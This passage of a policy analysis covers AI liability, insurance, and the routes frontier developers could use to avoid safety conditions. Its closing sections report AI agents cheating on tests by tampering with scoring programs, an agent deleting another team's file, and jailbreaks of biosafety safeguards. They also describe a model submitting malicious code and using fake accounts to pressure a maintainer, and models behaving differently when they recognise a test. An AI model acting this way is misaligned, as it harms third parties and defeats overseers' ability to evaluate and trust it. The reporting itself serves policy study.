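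These figures probably make the market look more generous than it is. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product's marketing named it, although the contract might not pay. They also counted only three threats as excluded by the ISO forms, because the public wording clearly excluded only those, but they acknowledged that a court might read it much more widely. The cover also does not match the harm that has occurred. When the researchers compared their list with 3,054 reported AI incidents, deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products advertised cover for it. Seven covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which accounted for none of the incidents.

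### Why frontier developers hardly felt the change

The retreat is a rough natural experiment in withdrawing insurance, since insurers did not base their exclusions on frontier developers' safety records. There is no good evidence that it led any frontier developer to improve its testing or security. The experiment is weak because the standard exclusions gave nobody a way to regain cover by taking more care, and because new state laws and lawsuits put pressure on developers in the same months. But there are also other reasons to expect withdrawing insurance to have little effect.

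The exclusions mainly affect the businesses that use AI models. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. For example, a company might pay $100,000 a year for a model that gives its clients bad advice and causes $5 million in losses. The company could recover at most $100,000 from the developer, and if its own insurer excludes AI, it would bear the other $4.9 million. That gives it a strong reason to demand better terms or a safer model. But only a few developers sell frontier models, and CSIS reports that even large customers accept terms from them that they would refuse from other suppliers.

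Frontier developers also had little insurance to lose. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, and Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Developers had almost no cover for catastrophes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

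A developer that loses even a good insurance policy saves the premium. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of a $300 million judgment and pays $8 million a year to insure against it. Its expected claims are $6 million a year, so if the insurer withdraws, the developer saves $2 million a year on average, though it must pay any judgment itself. A $300 million judgment could ruin a small company, but it is less than 0.25 percent of Anthropic's cash. In the decision rule, V is therefore close to zero for a rich developer's insurance, unless someone else requires the developer to have it.

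Business customers often require AI developers to carry insurance. Trout notes that general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling AI to large companies. But a developer could meet this requirement with a policy that excludes AI, so the requirement would lead developers to insure AI risks only if customers checked what the policy covered.

### Why a catastrophe is hard to insure

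Insurers set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few. Armilla and AIUC had been selling AI liability policies for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote. Losses so far range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed over a refund that its chatbot wrongly offered to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Older claims also become a poor guide to future losses as models improve. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

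A risk with few past claims can still be insurable if insurers recognise it. Trout's review of earlier catastrophes finds that life insurers, who had planned for pandemics, came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. American insurers commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion.

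Correlated claims are a more serious problem, because insurance works by spreading unrelated losses. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a developer's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

To see why, take an insurer with 10,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. Its expected claims are $100 million. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

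√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $10 million

so claims would rarely exceed $130 million. Now let all the clients use the same model, which has a 1 percent chance of failing for everyone. Expected claims are still $100 million, but they arrive as nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The insurer must keep about $10 billion available. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, it costs $500 million, and the premium has to be about $600 million, six times the expected claims. Few clients would pay that.

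The largest AI losses also have no clear upper limit. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance in total. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, which also backs their policies on the country's homes, cars and factories. A $1 trillion AI disaster would use up nearly all of it.

Insurers could pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. For a hurricane bond, wind speed can determine whether that happens. Leung and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI, since a trigger such as the length of a model's outage may not reflect the damage well. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated, because existing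 policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will grow, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary losses, but their argument is weaker for a failure that affects thousands of clients on the same day.

### How nuclear power became insurable

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance, and private insurers would not cover a full-scale accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with both problems by making private insurance a condition of a plant's licence and limiting the nuclear industry's liability. The insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk.

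Since January 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US nuclear plants, has required $500 million of private liability cover for each large reactor site. If an accident costs more, every operator of a large reactor must then contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $15.5 billion. The industry's liability is capped at around that amount, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes that the cap limits compensation but does not reduce the harm an accident could cause.

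In a $5 billion accident, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the operators would share the remaining $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors on the other side of the country would owe $470 million for an accident it did not cause. Unlike ordinary liability, this gives each operator a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

The insurers seem to have judged the risk well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The government's estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. American Nuclear Insurers also inspects the plants and charges more for those it considers riskier, and its ratings broadly agree with the regulator's reports. Trout and colleagues put the resulting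 differences in premiums at up to about 40 percent.

This is evidence that insurers can measure danger, but not that they reduced it. Every large American reactor must carry insurance, so there are no uninsured reactors for comparison, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants and can shut them down. The financial pressure may also be small. If a site paid $2 million a year in premiums, a 40 percent difference would be $800,000, less than a large reactor earns in a day when electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour.

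### Applying the nuclear model to AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed a similar arrangement for frontier developers. They alone would be strictly liable for certain AI catastrophes, up to a cap, and they would have to carry insurance. He argued that the cap should be well above what a developer could pay by itself. A cap at the nuclear figure of $15.5 billion would instead protect more than $115 billion that victims could otherwise claim from a developer with $131 billion in cash.

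An AI pool would also have far fewer members. CSIS describes a version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If five frontier developers shared a $20 billion fund, each would owe up to $4 billion, about 25 times the contribution for a reactor. The richest could afford that and would have good reason to watch one another's security. A newer company might not be able to pay when its share came due.

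CSIS adds that the time and place of a reactor accident are easy to identify. An AI failure could appear as thousands of separate losses in different industries, and the law would have to define which losses belonged to the same event. A fund limited to a few severe harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, would avoid much of this difficulty but would not cover the failures that worry ordinary insurers most.

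### Forbidding insurance for careless developers

American law already forbids some kinds of insurance. Under California's insurance code, an insurer is not liable for a loss its client caused wilfully, although it may cover negligence. Courts in California and New York also refuse to enforce cover for punitive damages, because the insurer would bear the punishment instead of the wrongdoer, though some other states allow such cover. Leung and colleagues note that insurers' contracts have long excluded intentional wrongdoing too, so a company that knowingly lies to investors about its AI is unlikely to be covered.

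These rules would rarely affect a developer that had merely neglected to test a model. A legislature could go further and forbid insurers from covering any frontier developer that lacks the required safeguards, so that the developer would have to pay for its own accidents. Whether this would make the developer more careful depends on how rich it is and how closely its insurer would have monitored it.

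The table compares a developer that has $1 billion with one that has only $50 million, assuming strict liability. Each developer's model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $200 million of harm, and a safeguard that costs $700,000 a year would halve that chance. Without the safeguard, a fair premium is $2 million a year.

| Insurance | Developer with $1 billion | Developer with $50 million |
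|---|---|---|
| None, because the state forbids it | Saves $1 million by adopting the safeguard, so adopts it. Victims receive $200 million | Saves $250,000, so does not adopt it. Victims receive $50 million |
| A policy with the same price for everyone | Saves nothing, so does not adopt it. Victims receive $200 million | Saves nothing, so does not adopt it. Victims receive $200 million |
| A policy with a 40 percent discount for the safeguard | Saves $800,000, so adopts it. Victims receive $200 million | Saves $800,000, so adopts it. Victims receive $200 million |

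The ban improves safety in only one comparison, where a rich developer would otherwise have bought a policy from an insurer that ignored its precautions. If the insurer gives a discount for the safeguard, the ban has no benefit when the developer is rich. When the developer is poor, the ban means that it doesn't adopt the safeguard and that victims lose three quarters of their compensation. The insurer's inspections would also end, as they did for the tankers that left the Western clubs.

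Banning insurance makes more sense for punitive damages, since victims receive compensation separately. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, a policy report on liability and insurance, also favours using punitive damages against uninsurable catastrophes. These damages would do little to make a developer careful if it could insure against them at a premium that didn't depend on its precautions.

For ordinary compensation, a legislature could require the insurer to pay the victims and then let the insurer recover the money from a developer that lacked the safeguards. British motor insurance works roughly this way for some drivers whom the insurer could otherwise refuse to cover. The developer would still bear the full loss, up to the value of its assets. The insurer would have a strong reason to check the safeguards beforehand, because a bankrupt developer could not repay it.

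### Requiring insurance

The simplest argument for compulsory insurance is that judgment-proof developers will not buy it voluntarily. The poor developer in the table would have to pay a discounted premium of $1.2 million to avoid an expected loss of only $500,000. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, modelled on the nuclear industry's. The report that favours punitive damages also proposes compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI.

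Trout proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophes and only from the developers of the most capable models, who could not use a subsidiary as their insurer. He doubts that insurers could cover damages too large for the biggest companies to pay themselves. He would still require them to buy insurance because developers are racing for market share, their founders tend to be optimistic, and each developer would suffer if a rival's disaster turned the public against AI.

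A post from the Institute for Law & AI explains that safety research is also worth more to the industry than to any one company. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $40 million in expected liability. No developer would pay for it alone, but a single insurer covering all five would, because it would save $200 million in claims. Trout therefore favours one specialist insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers. He works for AIUC, which could benefit from wider demand for AI insurance, although the company did not fund the paper.

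The strongest evidence against relying on insurers comes from cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers competed on price, asked clients for few security measures, and may have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Trout and colleagues reply that the best cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than average, which they attribute partly to better supervision of clients. They also cite a German survey in which losses at insured businesses rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy. But companies that buy insurance may already be more careful, and an insurer can keep its claims low just by choosing safe clients.

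Compulsory insurance also works only if insurers are willing to sell it. A $20 billion requirement would be about 67 times the coverage OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. If no insurer would provide that much, the requirement would work as a ban, and insurers would in effect decide which companies could train frontier models. A legislature could avoid this by first requiring only as much coverage as insurers can supply, then raising the amount as they gain experience.

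The government could insure the losses above that amount and charge developers according to their risk, as Trout has also suggested. In the earlier example, a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. If private insurers covered the first $20 billion, a fair price for insuring the remaining $980 billion would be $980 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $490 million, so the developer would pay $200 million for it, which it would not have done under strict liability alone. But nobody can yet say with confidence whether the chance is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If the government used the lower estimate, the safeguard would save only $49 million, and the developer would not pay for it.

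## How developers could avoid the loss

A developer that loses a legal protection may not have to bear the whole loss. It might pay its own claims, shift the risk to another company, keep its model private, leave the country or persuade the government to make an exception. In the decision rule, S is the cost of each route. American cannabis companies give some idea of how high S can go before an industry gives up, because they have operated for decades without protections that other businesses routinely have.

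### How cannabis companies do without federal protection

In 1970 Congress put marijuana in Schedule I, the most tightly controlled class of drugs. Nearly every state has since allowed medical use, and 24 states and the District of Columbia have removed some of their criminal penalties for recreational use. Selling recreational cannabis remains a federal crime everywhere, but recent administrations have not prioritized prosecuting businesses that obey state law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). For most of these companies, the practical burden is therefore being denied federal benefits.

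Cannabis businesses have grown anyway. New York's recreational shops sold $4.1 billion of cannabis between late 2022 and the autumn of 2026 (Angell, 2026, *New York Dispensaries Have Sold More Than $4 Billion In Recreational Marijuana*). National sales are harder to estimate. Thirty states and the District of Columbia collected nearly $3.6 billion in cannabis excise tax in the year to June 2026 (US Census Bureau, 2026, *Thirty States and the District of Columbia Collected Nearly $3.6 Billion*). If that tax averaged 12 percent of the price, sales were around $30 billion, though this is only a rough estimate because tax rates differ widely between states.

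Cannabis companies found substitutes for most of the legal protections and services they lacked. The US Patent and Trademark Office registers a brand only if its owner uses it lawfully in commerce, so it has refused to register trademarks for cannabis products. Companies registered their brands with individual states instead, or got federal trademarks for clothing sold under the same name. *Start Your Engines*, a commentary by the law firm Barclay Damon, notes that even well-established brands remained exposed to copycats. Many banks refused to serve cannabis companies because handling the proceeds of a federal crime can count as money laundering, so the companies relied on cash and a few willing local banks. Bankruptcy courts generally rejected their cases too. A failing company could go into receivership under state law, where a court-appointed manager sells the assets, but it could not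 force its creditors to accept a reorganisation as it might have in bankruptcy.

Tax deductions, by contrast, had no substitute. Section 280E of the tax code denies ordinary deductions to businesses that deal in Schedule I or II drugs. Suppose a shop sells $10 million of cannabis that cost it $6 million and spends another $3 million on wages and rent, leaving a profit of $1 million. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, a clothing shop with the same accounts would owe $210,000. The cannabis shop can subtract what it paid for its stock but not the wages or rent, so it owes 21 percent of $4 million, or $840,000. That is 84 percent of its profit, though the shop may still stay open.

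In April 2026, the Justice Department changed federal law for part of the industry by moving marijuana sold under state medical licences to the less restrictive Schedule III (Justice Department, 2026). The order frees those licence holders from Section 280E, and the Treasury also plans to give relief for past years. To handle marijuana lawfully, they must also register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The agency had registered hundreds of them by the end of October, but with restrictions that three companies challenged in court (Angell, 2026, *Medical Marijuana Companies Sue DEA In Federal Court*). Another suit, from Penn Health Group, brought the number of legal challenges to three (Angell, 2026, *DEA's Medical Marijuana Business Restrictions Under Rescheduling*). A deadline for early applicants passed on 29 November. Jackson (2026), in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working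 As Intended*, argues that the rules would suit a pharmaceutical drug, which cannabis is not.

Medical cannabis companies are recovering from the other losses more slowly. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, expected card networks to move slowly, though more banks might offer medical companies direct transfers between accounts. Several companies have applied for trademarks that name medical cannabis, partly to force a decision. Banner Witcoff's *Schedule III Rescheduling and Federal Cannabis Trademarks* warns that the trademark office could still refuse edible products, because they may break federal food and drug law. Recreational companies have gained nothing so far. A proposal to move all marijuana to Schedule III was awaiting a judge's decision in November, after the parties filed their final briefs (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).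 The change would end the tax penalty for recreational sellers but leave their sales illegal.

The cannabis industry survived because customers wanted its products and states licensed it. Its companies also faced the same handicaps as their competitors, as software companies did after *Alice*, so none of them lost business to a rival that had a trademark and paid normal taxes. A safety condition would be harsher because a developer that failed it could lose business to one that met it. But a frontier developer is far richer than a cannabis shop, and none of the four protections discussed here is worth 63 percent of its profit every year, the share that Section 280E costs the shop in the example.

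### Paying claims from the company's own funds

If insurers refuse to cover a developer, it can set money aside and pay its own claims. OpenAI has considered this and has also discussed forming a captive, an insurer that a business owns to cover its own risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* compares OpenAI's $300 million of cover with roughly $60 billion of investors' money, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that people disputed the coverage figure. Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already paid part of a claim itself, because its insurance did not fully cover its copyright settlement.

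Self-insurance replaces insurance but none of the other protections. Its main cost is that the developer can't use the reserve for anything else. If a developer keeps $2 billion in a captive insurer earning 4 percent a year when it could have earned 12 percent by investing in its business, self-insurance costs it $160 million a year. The cost is probably lower for Anthropic for now. Mowshowitz reports that the company still has most of the $141 billion it has raised, so it could build a reserve without cutting anything. That will change as its computing bills come due.

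Self-insurance is a fairly harmless way to avoid the loss when an accident is small, because the developer still pays for the damage. But no outside insurer inspects the developer, and a catastrophe would exhaust its reserve. A government that wants either the inspection or the extra money has to require a policy from an independent insurer, not from a captive insurer that the developer owns.

### Moving the risk to a subsidiary or a customer

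A developer that fails to get a liability shield could get roughly the same protection by putting its model in a subsidiary, because a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm. Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost would be $20 million a year if it kept the model itself. If it instead transferred the model to a subsidiary with $50 million in assets, the most it could lose would be that $50 million, and the expected cost would fall to $500,000 a year.

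There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has done this to escape liability, and it would be harder than the arithmetic suggests. If the parent had trained the model, victims could still sue it for its own negligence. The subsidiary would therefore have to do the training, which requires billions of dollars' worth of computing power. It might rent this from its parent, but a subsidiary with $50 million running a multibillion-dollar project would look suspicious, and courts can ignore the separation between two companies when the owner has abused it. Large customers would probably also ask the parent for a guarantee.

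Developers could use subsidiaries to get around a condition on patents or ownership more cheaply. One company in the group could hold the patents and train nothing, while another trained the unaudited models and held no patents. This would cost little more than lawyers' fees. To prevent it, lawmakers would have to apply the condition to the whole corporate group. For lawsuits, they could make the parent company liable or set a minimum level of capital for any company that trains or runs a frontier model.

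Developers already commonly shift liability to business customers, as OpenAI does in its standard contract, but these terms don't bind people who never agreed to them. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the patients can still sue the developer. The developer could make the customer whose product the criminal used promise to reimburse it, but a software company with $20 million can't cover a $2 billion loss.

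Contracts can also shift risk onto developers. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Even now, developers apparently cannot push every risk onto the companies they deal with. Where they can, a legislature could void the clauses that allow it, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would.

### Keeping a model inside the company

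Many safety conditions take effect when a developer releases or sells a model. Under the Illinois bill, developers were to follow their safety protocols before release. A rule against enforcing contracts for an unaudited model would have no effect if the developer had no such contracts. A developer could avoid both conditions by using the model only for its own work.

An unreleased model can be very useful to its developer. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus as a business plan centered on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic may delay, restrict or cancel a release if a model needs more testing. This is a sensible precaution, not a sign of evasion, but it means that a developer's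 most capable model may be one that no customer has seen. A condition tied to release could therefore fail to cover the developer's most dangerous system.

Developers use models internally, but holding one back just to avoid safeguards is hypothetical, and would usually cost more than it saved. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would add $2 billion a quarter, delaying it by three months would cost ten times as much as $200 million of safeguards. The calculation changes only if the safeguards would also slow internal research, or if the developer expects the research to be worth more than the sales.

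Internal use doesn't remove liability either. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were in a security test, not on sale. A developer that keeps its model secret also still needs legal protection against theft, perhaps more than one that releases its model. A legislature could prevent most of this avoidance by applying the condition from the start of training or the first internal use. Officials would then need to know that the model exists, so developers would have to report large training runs.

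### Moving abroad

Several personal-ads sites moved their registered addresses to other countries after Congress cut back their immunity. No frontier developer is known to be planning a similar move, and it would achieve less for them.

A US patent covers what happens in the United States, whoever owns it. A developer that moved to Canada would still need US patents to stop American rivals from copying it, and could lose them by failing the same condition. Americans hurt by its model could generally sue it in American courts if it did business in the United States, although they might struggle to collect if it had no American assets. Foreign insurers could replace American ones, and foreign courts could punish the theft of model weights in their own countries but couldn't reach a thief in California.

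Relocating therefore works best when the condition depends on where the developer trains or has its headquarters. If the condition applies to anyone who sells to Americans, the developer also has to give up its American customers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year. If half of this came from the United States, leaving the market would cost it about $34 billion a year, and the safeguards it avoided might cost a small fraction of that. Russia was in a much better position when it gave up Western insurance, because India and other countries would still buy its oil.

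Investors and computing sites also make it harder for developers to move abroad. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, has its main office in San Francisco, and has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. These ties are weaker than they look, because changing the place of incorporation would be easy and foreign companies can list on Nasdaq. Computing power is a stronger tie, because Anthropic would probably still owe much of what it has committed to spend on it even if it trained its models elsewhere. A developer could more plausibly rent some foreign capacity for a single training run and keep the rest of its business in America, which is another reason to tie the condition to sales.

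### Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights no longer has a trade secret in them to lose, and it doesn't need enforceable access contracts. It can still patent its methods, and people can still sue it, although it may argue that whoever modified the model caused the harm.

Some companies already publish their model weights, for commercial and scientific reasons unrelated to safety conditions. The cost depends on how a company makes money. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else can run, so publishing their best weights would put much of their income at risk. A company that earns its money from cloud computing, or wants to win users from a market leader, would lose much less. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so a penalty imposed after release is nearly useless, and the safeguards have to be in place before it. A developer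 with no secrets to protect would need a different reason to adopt them, such as liability or a direct order.

The best open-weight models now come from China, and they trail the best closed models by months rather than years. Their developers have little at stake in American law. DeepSeek, for example, was not applying for US patents on AI in 2025. Suppose American conditions worked perfectly on American companies, a closed model acquired a dangerous ability in January, and open-weight models lagged by six months. Anyone could then download a model with a similar ability by July, with or without safeguards. The conditions would have given hospitals and power companies half a year to repair the weaknesses that the closed model had found, which is useful but much less than control over the ability.

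The lag also helps the conditions work, because new dangers tend to appear first in the closed models of companies that depend on American customers. The conditions can therefore reach the developers that matter most at the frontier. A legislature could also extend them to some of the activity they would otherwise miss. Many American businesses would rather pay a local company to run a Chinese model than run it themselves, and the legislature could apply the conditions to that company.

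### Asking the government for an exception

The cheapest way to keep a protection may be to persuade the government not to withhold it. Medical cannabis companies benefited from such an exception long before the 2026 reform. Every year since the 2015 budget, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Courts have read this as a bar on prosecuting people who comply with those laws. The sales stayed illegal, but the chance of punishment fell to almost nothing for as long as Congress kept renewing the rule. A frontier developer could lobby for a similar budget provision barring an agency from spending money to enforce a safety condition. In the decision rule, q would drop to zero even though the statute remained law.

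OpenAI's early support for the Illinois bill is the closest a frontier developer has come to seeking special protection, and the company later disowned the liability shield. Full sponsorship, in which a government decides that it needs a developer's models and protects the company regardless of its safeguards, remains hypothetical in the United States. American law does offer a limited version in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), where the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from some lawsuits over faulty designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications and the contractor had followed them and warned of any dangers it alone knew about. A developer that built a model to the army's order might meet that test, but one that designed a general-purpose model and then sold it to the army would have trouble doing so.

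A legislature can't stop a later one from granting exceptions, but it can make exceptions expire unless lawmakers renew them. It can also require any agency that sponsors a developer to write the same safeguards into the contract. The agency would have strong leverage because, as a customer, it could refuse to pay.

The table shows how far each route would protect a developer from losing each benefit. "Ownership" covers trade secrets and enforceable contracts.

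| Route | Patents | Ownership | Liability shield | Insurance | Use by frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying its own claims | No help | No help | No help, since it pays the judgments | Replaces it, up to the developer's assets | Anthropic in part; OpenAI has considered it |
| Thin subsidiary | Works unless the condition covers the whole group | Works unless the condition covers the whole group | Works if courts respect the separation | Reduces the need | Hypothetical |
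| Shifting liability by contract | No help | No help | Works against customers, not strangers | Reduces the need | Common |
| Internal use only | Reduces the need, since rivals see less | Avoids sales contracts, but not theft | Reduces the number of likely victims | Reduces the need, since no customer demands a policy | Common before release; hypothetical as avoidance |
| Moving abroad | No help in the US market | Helps only against thieves abroad | Makes judgments harder to collect | Foreign insurers can replace it | Hypothetical |
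| Releasing the weights | No help | Leaves no secret weights to protect | Little help | No help | Common among Chinese developers, for other reasons |
| Government exception | Works if granted | Works if granted | Works if granted | Works if granted | OpenAI backed a state bill with a shield, then disowned the shield |

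## Deciding whether a system had the required safeguards

A developer that can't easily get around a safety condition may still ignore it if nobody can tell whether the developer complied. How often judgments about compliance are wrong depends on who makes them, when they make them, and what evidence they use.

### Who decides, and who bears the burden of proof

A private certifier can judge a model before its release, when the developer can still fix the problems the certifier finds. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot of this kind in 2026. According to Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's bill, the state would approve up to five verifiers, and companies that passed would gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. The developer bears the burden of proof, because an unconvinced certifier can withhold its approval. But the certifier has to predict how the model will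 behave after release.

A government agency can decide whether a system had the required safeguards when the developer applies for the legal protection. People who apply for a government benefit in the United States usually have to show that they qualify, but the patent office must grant a patent unless an examiner can justify refusing it. Anyone who later challenges the patent in court needs clear and convincing evidence that it is invalid. If Congress added a safety condition to patent law without changing these rules, examiners with no expertise in AI safety would have to show that a developer had not met it.

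Withdrawing a protection is harder than refusing to grant it, because the Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes away something a company is entitled to. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They also warn that agencies' procedures may be too slow for AI.

A court usually decides after an accident whether the system had the required safeguards. It can learn what the model did and order the developer to hand over its records, but denying the developer legal protection then cannot undo the harm. Who bears the burden of proof depends on how the legislature writes the law. If having the safeguards is a defence, the developer must prove that it had them. Under a presumption like the one in the Ohio bill, the victim must prove that the developer doesn't deserve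 protection. In a trade secret case, the developer must prove that it took reasonable measures to keep the secret.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 60 of 100 developers have the required safeguards and 40 do not, and the evidence is unclear for a fifth of each group. If developers must prove they have the safeguards, all 40 without them lose the protection, but so do 12 that have them. If their opponents must prove the safeguards are missing, all 60 developers with safeguards keep the protection, but so do eight without them. Under either rule, adopting safeguards lowers a developer's chance of losing the protection by 80 percentage points, from 100 percent to 20 percent under the first and from 80 percent to zero under the second.

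A developer that has to prove its system had the required safeguards will keep thorough records. But if a careless developer's opponents have to prove the safeguards were missing, it gains by keeping no records. Since the developer controls most of the evidence, it should normally bear the burden of proof.

### Paperwork, process and behaviour

A paperwork condition, like the one in the RISE Act, requires the developer only to publish or file certain documents. Officials can check this quickly and will rarely disagree about it. But a company can file every document without looking hard for danger. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. The paper still favours documentation that records the risks a company considered and why it accepted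 them. A court could later compare such a record with what happened.

A process condition requires the developer to take steps such as testing for dangerous abilities or restricting access to the model's weights. It suits security well because an inspector can check whether the weights are encrypted and which employees can access them. It is harder to judge whether testing is adequate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that talk of "auditing" is therefore premature. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science*, which ordered a study of independent verifiers, directs the commission to consider whether measurable indicators of risk are available. For now, an inspector can use a process condition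 to confirm that a developer tested for a danger, but not that the tests would have detected it.

A condition on measured behaviour limits how often a model may do something wrong. The developer can meet the limit with whichever safeguard costs least, and officials can apply a number more consistently than an auditor's opinion. However, it is hard to find a test reliable enough to base legal protections on.

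### How a 5 percent limit would work

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. One of the tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 computing environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

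OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. If a law offered a liability shield only for models that cheated in 5 percent of runs or fewer, OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify for these models but Google would not.

A system close to the threshold could pass or fail by chance. If the test consisted of 500 independent runs, Fable 5.2's true cheating rate could plausibly be from about 2.5 to 6 percent. A model that really cheats 6 percent of the time would have about a one-in-five chance of passing with a score of 5 percent or less. If its developer could run the test five times and submit the best result, that chance would rise to about two in three, so the law would have to limit retakes or count every attempt.

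The wording of a test's instructions can also affect the result. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks with increasingly strict instructions not to cheat. The overall rate of cheating fell from 33 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more when the instructions were stricter. A developer that could choose the instructions could therefore improve its score without changing its model.

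Two tests of the same behaviour can also disagree. Gray Swan gave Fable 5.2 and an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, the same score of 4.1 percent. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. Both models would pass a 5 percent limit on Gray Swan's test and fail it on this benchmark. Even a good test may undercount cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates in its own tests as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

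A model that never cheats on office tasks could still help someone build a weapon, so a legislature would need a separate limit for each danger. The right limit also depends on how often people can try. Gray Swan found that attackers got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse in 2.9 percent of single attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A 5 percent limit might be reasonable for cheating on office work but far too high for help with biological weapons.

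### When a model recognises the test

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they stay out of training data. This makes it harder for a developer to contest a failure, but a certifier could publish its methods and release old questions after replacing them. Keeping the questions private doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested and behaving differently.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project while UK AISI was testing models' hacking abilities with internet access. The model then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

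The institute later replayed the scenario in simulations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. If they were, a certifier could approve a model that would behave much worse with real customers.

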